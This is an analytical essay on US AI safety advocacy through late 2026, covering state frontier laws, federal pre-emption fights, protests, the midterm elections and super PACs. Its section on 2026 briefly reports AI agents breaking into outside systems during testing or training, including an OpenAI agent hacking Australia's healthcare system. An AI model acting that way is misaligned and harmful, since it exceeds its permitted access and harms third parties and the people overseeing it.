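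New York followed with the RAISE Act. Legislators passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. It has similar rules on published safety plans, but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The negotiations also cut the maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois legislators have since passed a frontier AI bill, SB 315.

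These laws restore part of what advocates lost when Trump revoked Biden's order. California also requires companies to publish documents that anyone can read, whereas under the order they reported privately to the Commerce Department. But California doesn't require companies to report large training runs before they start, which the federal survey did. Because the state laws are statutes, a new governor can't revoke them by executive order.

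Advocates turned to the states because Congress wasn't passing laws, and they did so while they still had friends in the executive branch. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, when Biden was president and the American AI Safety Institute was three months old. So I don't think the closure in Washington explains the move very well, though the states mattered more after January 2025 because less was happening elsewhere.

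Meyer (1993), in *Institutionalizing Dissent*, argues that American government splits power among so many bodies that challengers can usually get a hearing somewhere, but that this tends to absorb and scatter a movement. The shrinking of SB 1047 into SB 53 fits that description fairly well, though AI safety advocates did win rules that companies have to obey, while the nuclear freeze campaigners mostly got symbolic votes.

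### The fight over pre-emption

Congress can close the state route to advocates. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, and Congress can bar states from regulating a subject even if it sets no rules of its own. Many technology companies and investors want Congress to do this for AI because they don't want to follow fifty sets of rules.

House Republicans first tried to block state AI laws in May 2025, when they passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of them for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied a version of the ban to federal money for broadband. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect children and musicians from AI, negotiated a shorter ban with him and then abandoned the deal. On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

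That number exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once it was clear he had lost. But the result showed that pre-empting state laws without putting federal rules in their place could split the Republican Party. Several Republican governors and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, had publicly opposed it.

AI safety advocates opposed the ban, but they were not the main reason it failed. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht credits popular support for regulation, which Bannon and Blackburn conveyed to their colleagues. He thinks senators found that support convincing because it looked genuine. PauseAI campaigned against the ban, but Leicht says its efforts "paled dramatically" beside Bannon's.

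Republican leaders tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill and failed again. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order instead. A president can't override state laws by himself, so the order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered most burdensome, and states with laws on that list could lose some of their federal broadband funding. The order also called for a draft federal law that would override state ones, though not on subjects such as child safety.

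The order criticised only one state law by name, Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. The frontier laws may be less tempting targets because they require little more than the large developers had already promised to do. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it.

California and New York still had their frontier laws in October 2026, and Congress had not passed a statute to pre-empt them. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's draft bill to fund the American testing centre contains a pre-emption clause, so Transformer's article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gave it almost no chance of passing in that Congress.

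Advocates face a harder choice over that bill than they did over the moratorium. Most of them already wanted a national law, and a strong one would be worth more than three or four modest state laws. But a weak federal law with a pre-emption clause would leave them with less than they have now, and states could not step in if a later administration stopped enforcing it.

### The turn to the public

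Some advocates also took their case to people outside politics. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run or helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, had spent decades writing mainly for a small technical readership. In September 2025 they published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public, and Soares toured to promote it. That year a few activists went on hunger strike. One of them, Michaël Trazzi, told Transformer that you put pressure on a company "by actually being annoying", which was why he spent a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices.

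The crowds have been small. In March 2026 Trazzi organised Stop the AI Race, a march on AI companies in San Francisco, where Soares and Holly Elmore of PauseAI US spoke. Transformer put turnout at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. Soares and his co-author also want a march on Washington, but in 2026 one supporter found that only a little over 1,000 people had committed to going. The nuclear freeze campaign brought nearly a thousand times that many people onto the streets of New York.

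AI safety advocates also have few allied organisations. A coalition in Pittsburgh has recruited two trade unions with about 1,000 members each and the University of Pittsburgh's student Democrats. Bernie Sanders visited Yudkowsky and Soares in February 2026 and has warned publicly about the danger. These gains are real, but far smaller than winning the support of the Catholic bishops would be.

Social Change Lab, a British research group, concluded in 2025 that no AI safety movement yet existed. In *Where is the AI safety movement?*, published by Waging Nonviolence, the group notes that strikes by Hollywood writers and protests by Google staff had dealt with particular harms and never combined into one movement. It lists political opportunity, meaning a system open to change, among the things a movement needs. Meyer's research suggests nearly the opposite for well-connected experts, who turn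 to the public when the system shuts them out.

### Leicht's case against a movement

Leicht thinks advocates should not try to build a popular movement. He notes that most people who dislike AI worry about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies rather than extinction, so a movement would have to recruit them on those grounds. The new recruits would then outnumber the founders. With a populist presidential election likely in 2028, Leicht expects their easier causes to take over.

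He also thinks AI safety is badly suited to slogans. A movement holds together around a fixed demand, but the useful demands in AI policy keep changing. If advocates had built a mass campaign in 2023 for a pause at the level of GPT-4, they would now be stuck with a demand that makes no sense. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying, but nobody can see the risk of an AI catastrophe go down.

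Leicht also argues that advocates could lose the influence they already have. In his view, politicians listen to public worry about AI because it seems spontaneous. If donors pay to organise it, opponents can call it fake, which would discredit even the people whom nobody paid. The public would also judge careful policy researchers by the movement's worst moments. Leicht accepts that radicals sometimes help moderates, but only when people can tell them apart, which is difficult if the same donors fund both.

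Events since he wrote give him some support. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. A year earlier, the Center for AI Safety had parted with John Sherman, its new head of public engagement, after just over two weeks because he had told podcast listeners that a proper reaction to the AI race would be to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the remark.

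Others fear polarisation more than embarrassment. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who used to work on environmental policy, told Transformer that climate change had become a partisan issue in America and that AI safety must avoid this "at all costs". His group accepts anyone who supports a pause, whatever their reasons. That might keep it bipartisan, or it might make the takeover Leicht describes easier.

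### The case for a constituency

Those who favour a movement reply that advocates will lose without one. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI in any case and will listen to whichever groups are organised. He doesn't think AI safety advocates can match the industry's money and influence by argument. The industry was already putting tens of millions of dollars into election campaigns. Advocates would need allies who want something else from the same law.

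Sherman, who now runs his own group, says advocates should go to people worried about their children or a nearby data centre. He thinks the insiders who look down on this are "not getting anywhere". Existential risk already ranks last among the public's worries about AI, so on this view a broad coalition would do little to lower its ranking.

The population control movement supports their basic point, since it had almost nobody to call on when Reagan turned against it. But even a large constituency may not be enough. The nuclear freeze campaign had as much public support as any arms control campaign could hope for, and it still lost in the Senate, and Reagan was reelected in a landslide.

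It also suggests that Leicht may be worrying about the wrong kind of takeover. Centrist politicians did much of the damage to the freeze by adopting its language and weakening its content. The AI equivalent would be a senator who praises AI safety at a rally and votes for a transparency law with no audits. Advocates would face that risk even if they built no movement, as the fate of SB 1047 suggests.

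I find Leicht's point about changing demands the most convincing part of his case, and his alternative is sensible. He prefers narrow groups that represent real constituencies, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual images of children. Encode also co-sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53. But the biggest successes in the states depended on friendly legislators and governors, much as Biden's order had depended on friendly officials. A few narrow groups may not be enough to defend those state laws if Congress seriously tries to remove them.

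### How well does the peace movement pattern fit?

The order of events is partly right. Yudkowsky and Soares spent years persuading experts before writing for the general public in the year the White House closed to advocates. Jenkins and colleagues' suggestion that people protest less while they have access also looks reasonable here.

Public campaigning began before the White House closed to advocates. The pause letter and PauseAI both date from 2023, when access was at its best. Nobody seems to have counted AI protests year by year, so it's impossible to say how much they grew after January 2025. AI models also kept improving over the same period, which might have led more people to protest under any president.

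The bigger problem is that most advocates were never desperate in Meyer's sense. They had lost access to the White House, but they could still lobby state governments in Sacramento and Albany, and Congress hadn't shut them out. By mid-2026, by advocates' own count, 39 members of Congress, 18 of them Republicans, had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. People who can still get meetings have less reason to protest outside an office.

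Meyer's account of how movements decline may prove more useful than his account of how they start. Supporters of the nuclear freeze stopped campaigning when Reagan began to sound as if he shared their fears, before he had agreed to much. AI campaigners could find it harder to recruit under a president who talks about the danger than under one who ignores it.

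## Did the incidents and elections of 2026 reopen access?

In 2026 AI agents broke into outside computer systems while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing or training them. AI safety advocates had warned for years that companies might lose control of their models, but they had little to show sceptical senators except arguments and laboratory experiments. The break-ins gave them cases with real victims. By December, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) had reported to a general audience that models had "gone rogue" and that this raised fears of AI escaping human control altogether.

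On 3 November 2026, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Under political opportunity theory, this is a possible opening for the advocates. But the new Congress does not meet until January 2027, and Donald Trump remains president until January 2029. By early December 2026, the advocates were getting far more attention than a year earlier but had not won a new federal law.

### The White House response

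Trump took his most substantial step in June, before the companies disclosed the breaches. His Executive Order 14409 directs national security agencies to build a classified test of how capable AI models are at cyberattacks. If a model reaches a secret threshold, the government asks its developer to hand it over for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. This would give officials a closer look at the model than the reports Biden's order had required from companies, but developers can decline.

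The Federation of American Scientists objects that no outside expert can catch a mistake, because the NSA both sets the standard and applies it. The government hasn't published a definition of the models covered or any criteria for choosing the trusted partners. The Federation wants the assessments checked by federally funded research centres, which don't depend on money from AI developers. The tests would stay secret, but the NSA would no longer be the only body judging them.

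The incidents did not persuade Trump to accept binding rules. In mid-September, according to Axios, he said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. On 29 September he and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for internal controls and outside auditors. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and AP reports that his administration hasn't said how it will monitor them. Biden's officials never set up a way to check whether companies kept their 2023 pledges.

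Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials who will coordinate federal AI policy under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The group has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government should do, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) adds that it will examine how companies report AI-related hacks and other incidents. This review is the closest the administration has come to restoring the reporting duty it abolished, but the Force is looking for improvements under existing powers.

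Advocates may get a hearing. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the Force plans to consult public interest groups, along with consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. But some of the Force's leaders will probably be hard to persuade. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high". Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* notes that another leader, Scott Kupor, used to be a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm whose founders have paid for much of the campaign against AI regulation.

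Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), also helps to lead the Force. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. This is a change from 2025, when Trump's AI Action Plan treated FTC investigations as a possible burden on the industry. The FTC can legally require companies to hand over documents, so its inquiry is the only part of the federal response that they can't decline. But the agency enforces consumer protection and competition laws, which Congress didn't write to address catastrophic risks.

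### The industry divides

Tarrow counts splits within the elite as an opportunity for a movement, and the AI industry split publicly in the autumn of 2026. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for placing outside evaluators in the companies, coordination on the speed of development, and global cooperation. Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself, and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's view, but Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. Employees of AI companies also issued an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

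In late November, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that recent advances had raised doubts about whether future models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Mills (2026), in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*, reports that senators quickly took up the issue. Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, demanded independent examiners inside the companies, a demand that closely resembles Amodei's first proposal. Bernie Sanders called for a pause.

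Warnings from company leaders are useful to advocates because a politician can't easily dismiss them as hostility to technology. But the leaders don't want what Sanders wants. His bill would suspend advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety requirements, and would permanently ban superintelligence. Companies that violated it could be broken up, and their executives could go to prison for decades. OpenAI, by contrast, has described gradually raising limits on AI's intelligence as safety techniques improve, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

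OpenAI's leaders were also divided. Altman endorsed pacing in September, but the company's president, Greg Brockman, had already given $25 million to a group that campaigns against strict regulation.

### Two rival campaign funds

That group was Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that can spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. It wants light federal regulation that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and is backed by Anthropic. Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit on the condition that none of the money paid for election campaigns.

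Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and ten of its 17 candidates for Congress won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, according to NDTV Profit, which published its count while two of the races were still undecided. These success rates, about 59% and 85%, are very weak evidence of which side voters preferred.

Leading the Future spread its money across many safe seats, often backing candidates with no real record on AI. This approach produces a high success rate whatever voters think. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, calls it a "back the winners" strategy, which buys or rewards loyalty as well as improving the donor's statistics. Days before the election, Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election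 races. Public First, by contrast, put almost a quarter of its money into one primary and lost.

That primary, held in June, was for the Democratic nomination for a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, ran in it. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, which makes the result a less clear warning to other legislators.

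This victory also hurt Leading the Future. The race mobilised AI safety advocates, and Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million after OpenAI's staff protested. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he wouldn't give again. The network also lost the South Carolina Senate race, the competitive general election where it had spent the most. It had put more than $4 million behind the Republican Darline Graham, whom her Democratic opponent called "Data Center Darline".

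Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. Public First spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama, but he then lost to a Democrat. A candidate's party seems to have mattered more than which part of the AI industry paid for the advertisements.

A super PAC also can't be sure that the candidates it supports will take its side. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who came out in favour of state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails. But the network mostly wants to stop or weaken bills, and a few well-placed objections can do that, so it doesn't need 41 loyal members of Congress.

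The advocates gained at least two House members who know the subject well. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped design Colorado's AI law, both won seats. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, has introduced legislation on testing AI systems for nuclear risks.

### What were people voting against?

The polls look encouraging for supporters of AI regulation. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Asked about data centres, 23% called them crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. Voters also approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centres or, in at least one case, a type of battery storage. Ohio banned new data centres outright.

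Yet Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report that the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher among voters' concerns. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans also opposed having a data centre nearby but still voted mainly for Republicans.

Two facts point to a wider revolt against the president's party. The president's party nearly always loses House seats in midterm elections, and in 2026 Republicans lost in places as conservative as Kansas and South Carolina. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas also lost, even though he had changed his position on data centres. He had once promised to make his state the "epicenter of AI development", then announced that it would stop issuing permits for data centres. His opponent attacked the announcement as a pause "in name only", so voters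 who cared about the issue may not have believed Abbott.

The best evidence that data centres influenced votes is an August survey of 1,000 adults, which the researchers describe in The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. People who opposed data centres preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48% to 25%, and the link remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But a single survey can't show whether opposition to data centres or the preference for Democrats came first. Trump had loudly championed data centres, and some people may have turned against them because they already opposed him.

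In the same survey, people explained in their own words why they objected. Environmental damage came up in 28% of answers, quality of life in 15% and utility costs in 10%. Only 13% mentioned a general distrust of AI or its makers. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, argues that data centres stand for broader concerns, including the fear of losing one's job to a machine. He may be right, because a data centre is one of the few parts of the AI industry that people can see. Even so, a law that makes AI safer does not help workers who fear being replaced by it.

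Leicht foresaw roughly this problem when he warned that voters' other grievances about AI would overshadow the advocates' own. A politician could satisfy many of these voters by lowering electricity bills, without considering what frontier models can do. Chuck Schumer, who ran the Senate's AI forums in 2023, named protection from data centres' energy costs as one of his priorities two days after the election.

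Advocates' demands have some support. A Reuters poll in October found that most voters wanted new regulation and thought Trump and Congress weren't taking AI's risks seriously enough. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia spoke of human extinction in his victory speech, while attacking technology billionaires for building bunkers. Voters would probably accept compulsory testing of advanced models, but it isn't clear that many would punish a senator for failing to pass it.

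### Congress after the vote

Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that technology shares fell sharply two days after the election, partly because investors feared the new Congress would slow AI development. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and have a 56–44 majority in the Senate. Those majorities are too small to legislate over Trump's opposition. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republicans in the House.

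But the majority can investigate without Republican votes. In October Zoe Lofgren and other senior House Democrats asked five companies to describe their security practices and report cases in which AI tools had done things their designers didn't intend. They were in the minority and could not compel answers, but from January Democratic committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas. Greg Casar, who leads the House progressives, wants AI executives to testify under oath.

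Who will run these investigations is unsettled. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, hasn't ruled out a special House committee on AI, but some incoming chairs have lobbied against it to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee with the House, but he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Schumer on 1 December. Schumer hasn't taken a position, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

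Both parties still have members who want to cooperate. In November more than two dozen House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Nathaniel Moran. The caucus plans to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised. Such a caucus would have been very useful to advocates during the summer's incidents.

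The main frontier AI bill, by contrast, may become stricter. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which she introduced with the Republican Jay Obernolte. Her new version would expand incident reporting, require audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement, and leave stricter state laws in place. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, which would make it harder to find four Republican senators to support the bill.

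Democrats could instead attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass. The leaders of both parties in the House already support adding chip export restrictions to this year's defence bill, after a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with China. This fits Kingdon's theory rather well, because several chip bills were ready when the scandal broke. But the scandal had nothing to do with rogue agents, and keeping advanced chips from China wouldn't require American companies to test their models.

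Some senators want to act before January, including Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who called it "absolutely indefensible" to put the issue off until next year. On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. He cited the Australian prime minister's disclosure that an OpenAI agent had hacked into the country's healthcare system, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. Sanders still thinks Trump might sign something. He told NPR that Trump "changes his mind every day", according to McQue (2026), *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, though that would also make any promise from Trump hard to rely on.

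### Compared with 2023

| | 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the opening | ChatGPT and warnings about future models | Real breaches, anger about data centres, and an election |
| Main allies | White House officials, senators from both parties, company leaders | Congressional Democrats, some Republicans, company leaders and employees |
| Party positions | Mostly unformed | Democrats want new rules; Republicans in Congress are divided; Trump opposes mandatory rules |
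| Likely instruments | Company pledges, an executive order, a testing institute | Company pledges, investigations, and clauses in bills that must pass |

The evidence of danger was much stronger in 2026 than in 2023, yet the White House did less to bind the companies. Biden had responded to warnings with a legal duty to report, while Trump responded to actual break-ins with a voluntary accord, at a time when the government's own testing centre had no permanent director. This suggests that public attention alone is not enough to open a government. Attention did change Trump's behaviour somewhat, since his administration had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in 2025 but was asking for outside auditors in 2026, but who held office seems to have decided what kind of measure followed.

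The change is uneven across McAdam's dimensions. Congress has become more open, and advocates have more allies there and in the companies. The White House is willing to discuss the danger but remains closed to people who want legal duties. Old alignments are also loosening as Republicans like Donalds break with the industry's donors. Repression has changed least. No one is stopping advocates from campaigning, although Collin Burns had already lost his job at the testing centre because of the White House's hostility to Anthropic.

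Voter pressure is the biggest change since 2023. Advocates then depended on a few officials, and politicians risked little by ignoring them. Members of Congress now have an electoral reason to act on AI, even if many voters are thinking of data centres. But electoral pressure is also making AI a party issue. Biden's executive order suffered because Republicans saw it as his, and a law that Democrats wrote alone could meet the same hostility.

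So far the advocates have mostly gained meetings with officials rather than concessions, like the 1968 protesters in Eisinger's study. The Force's report, due around the start of February, could change that if it recommends compulsory incident reporting. Trump could impose some such requirements without Congress, as Biden did in 2023.
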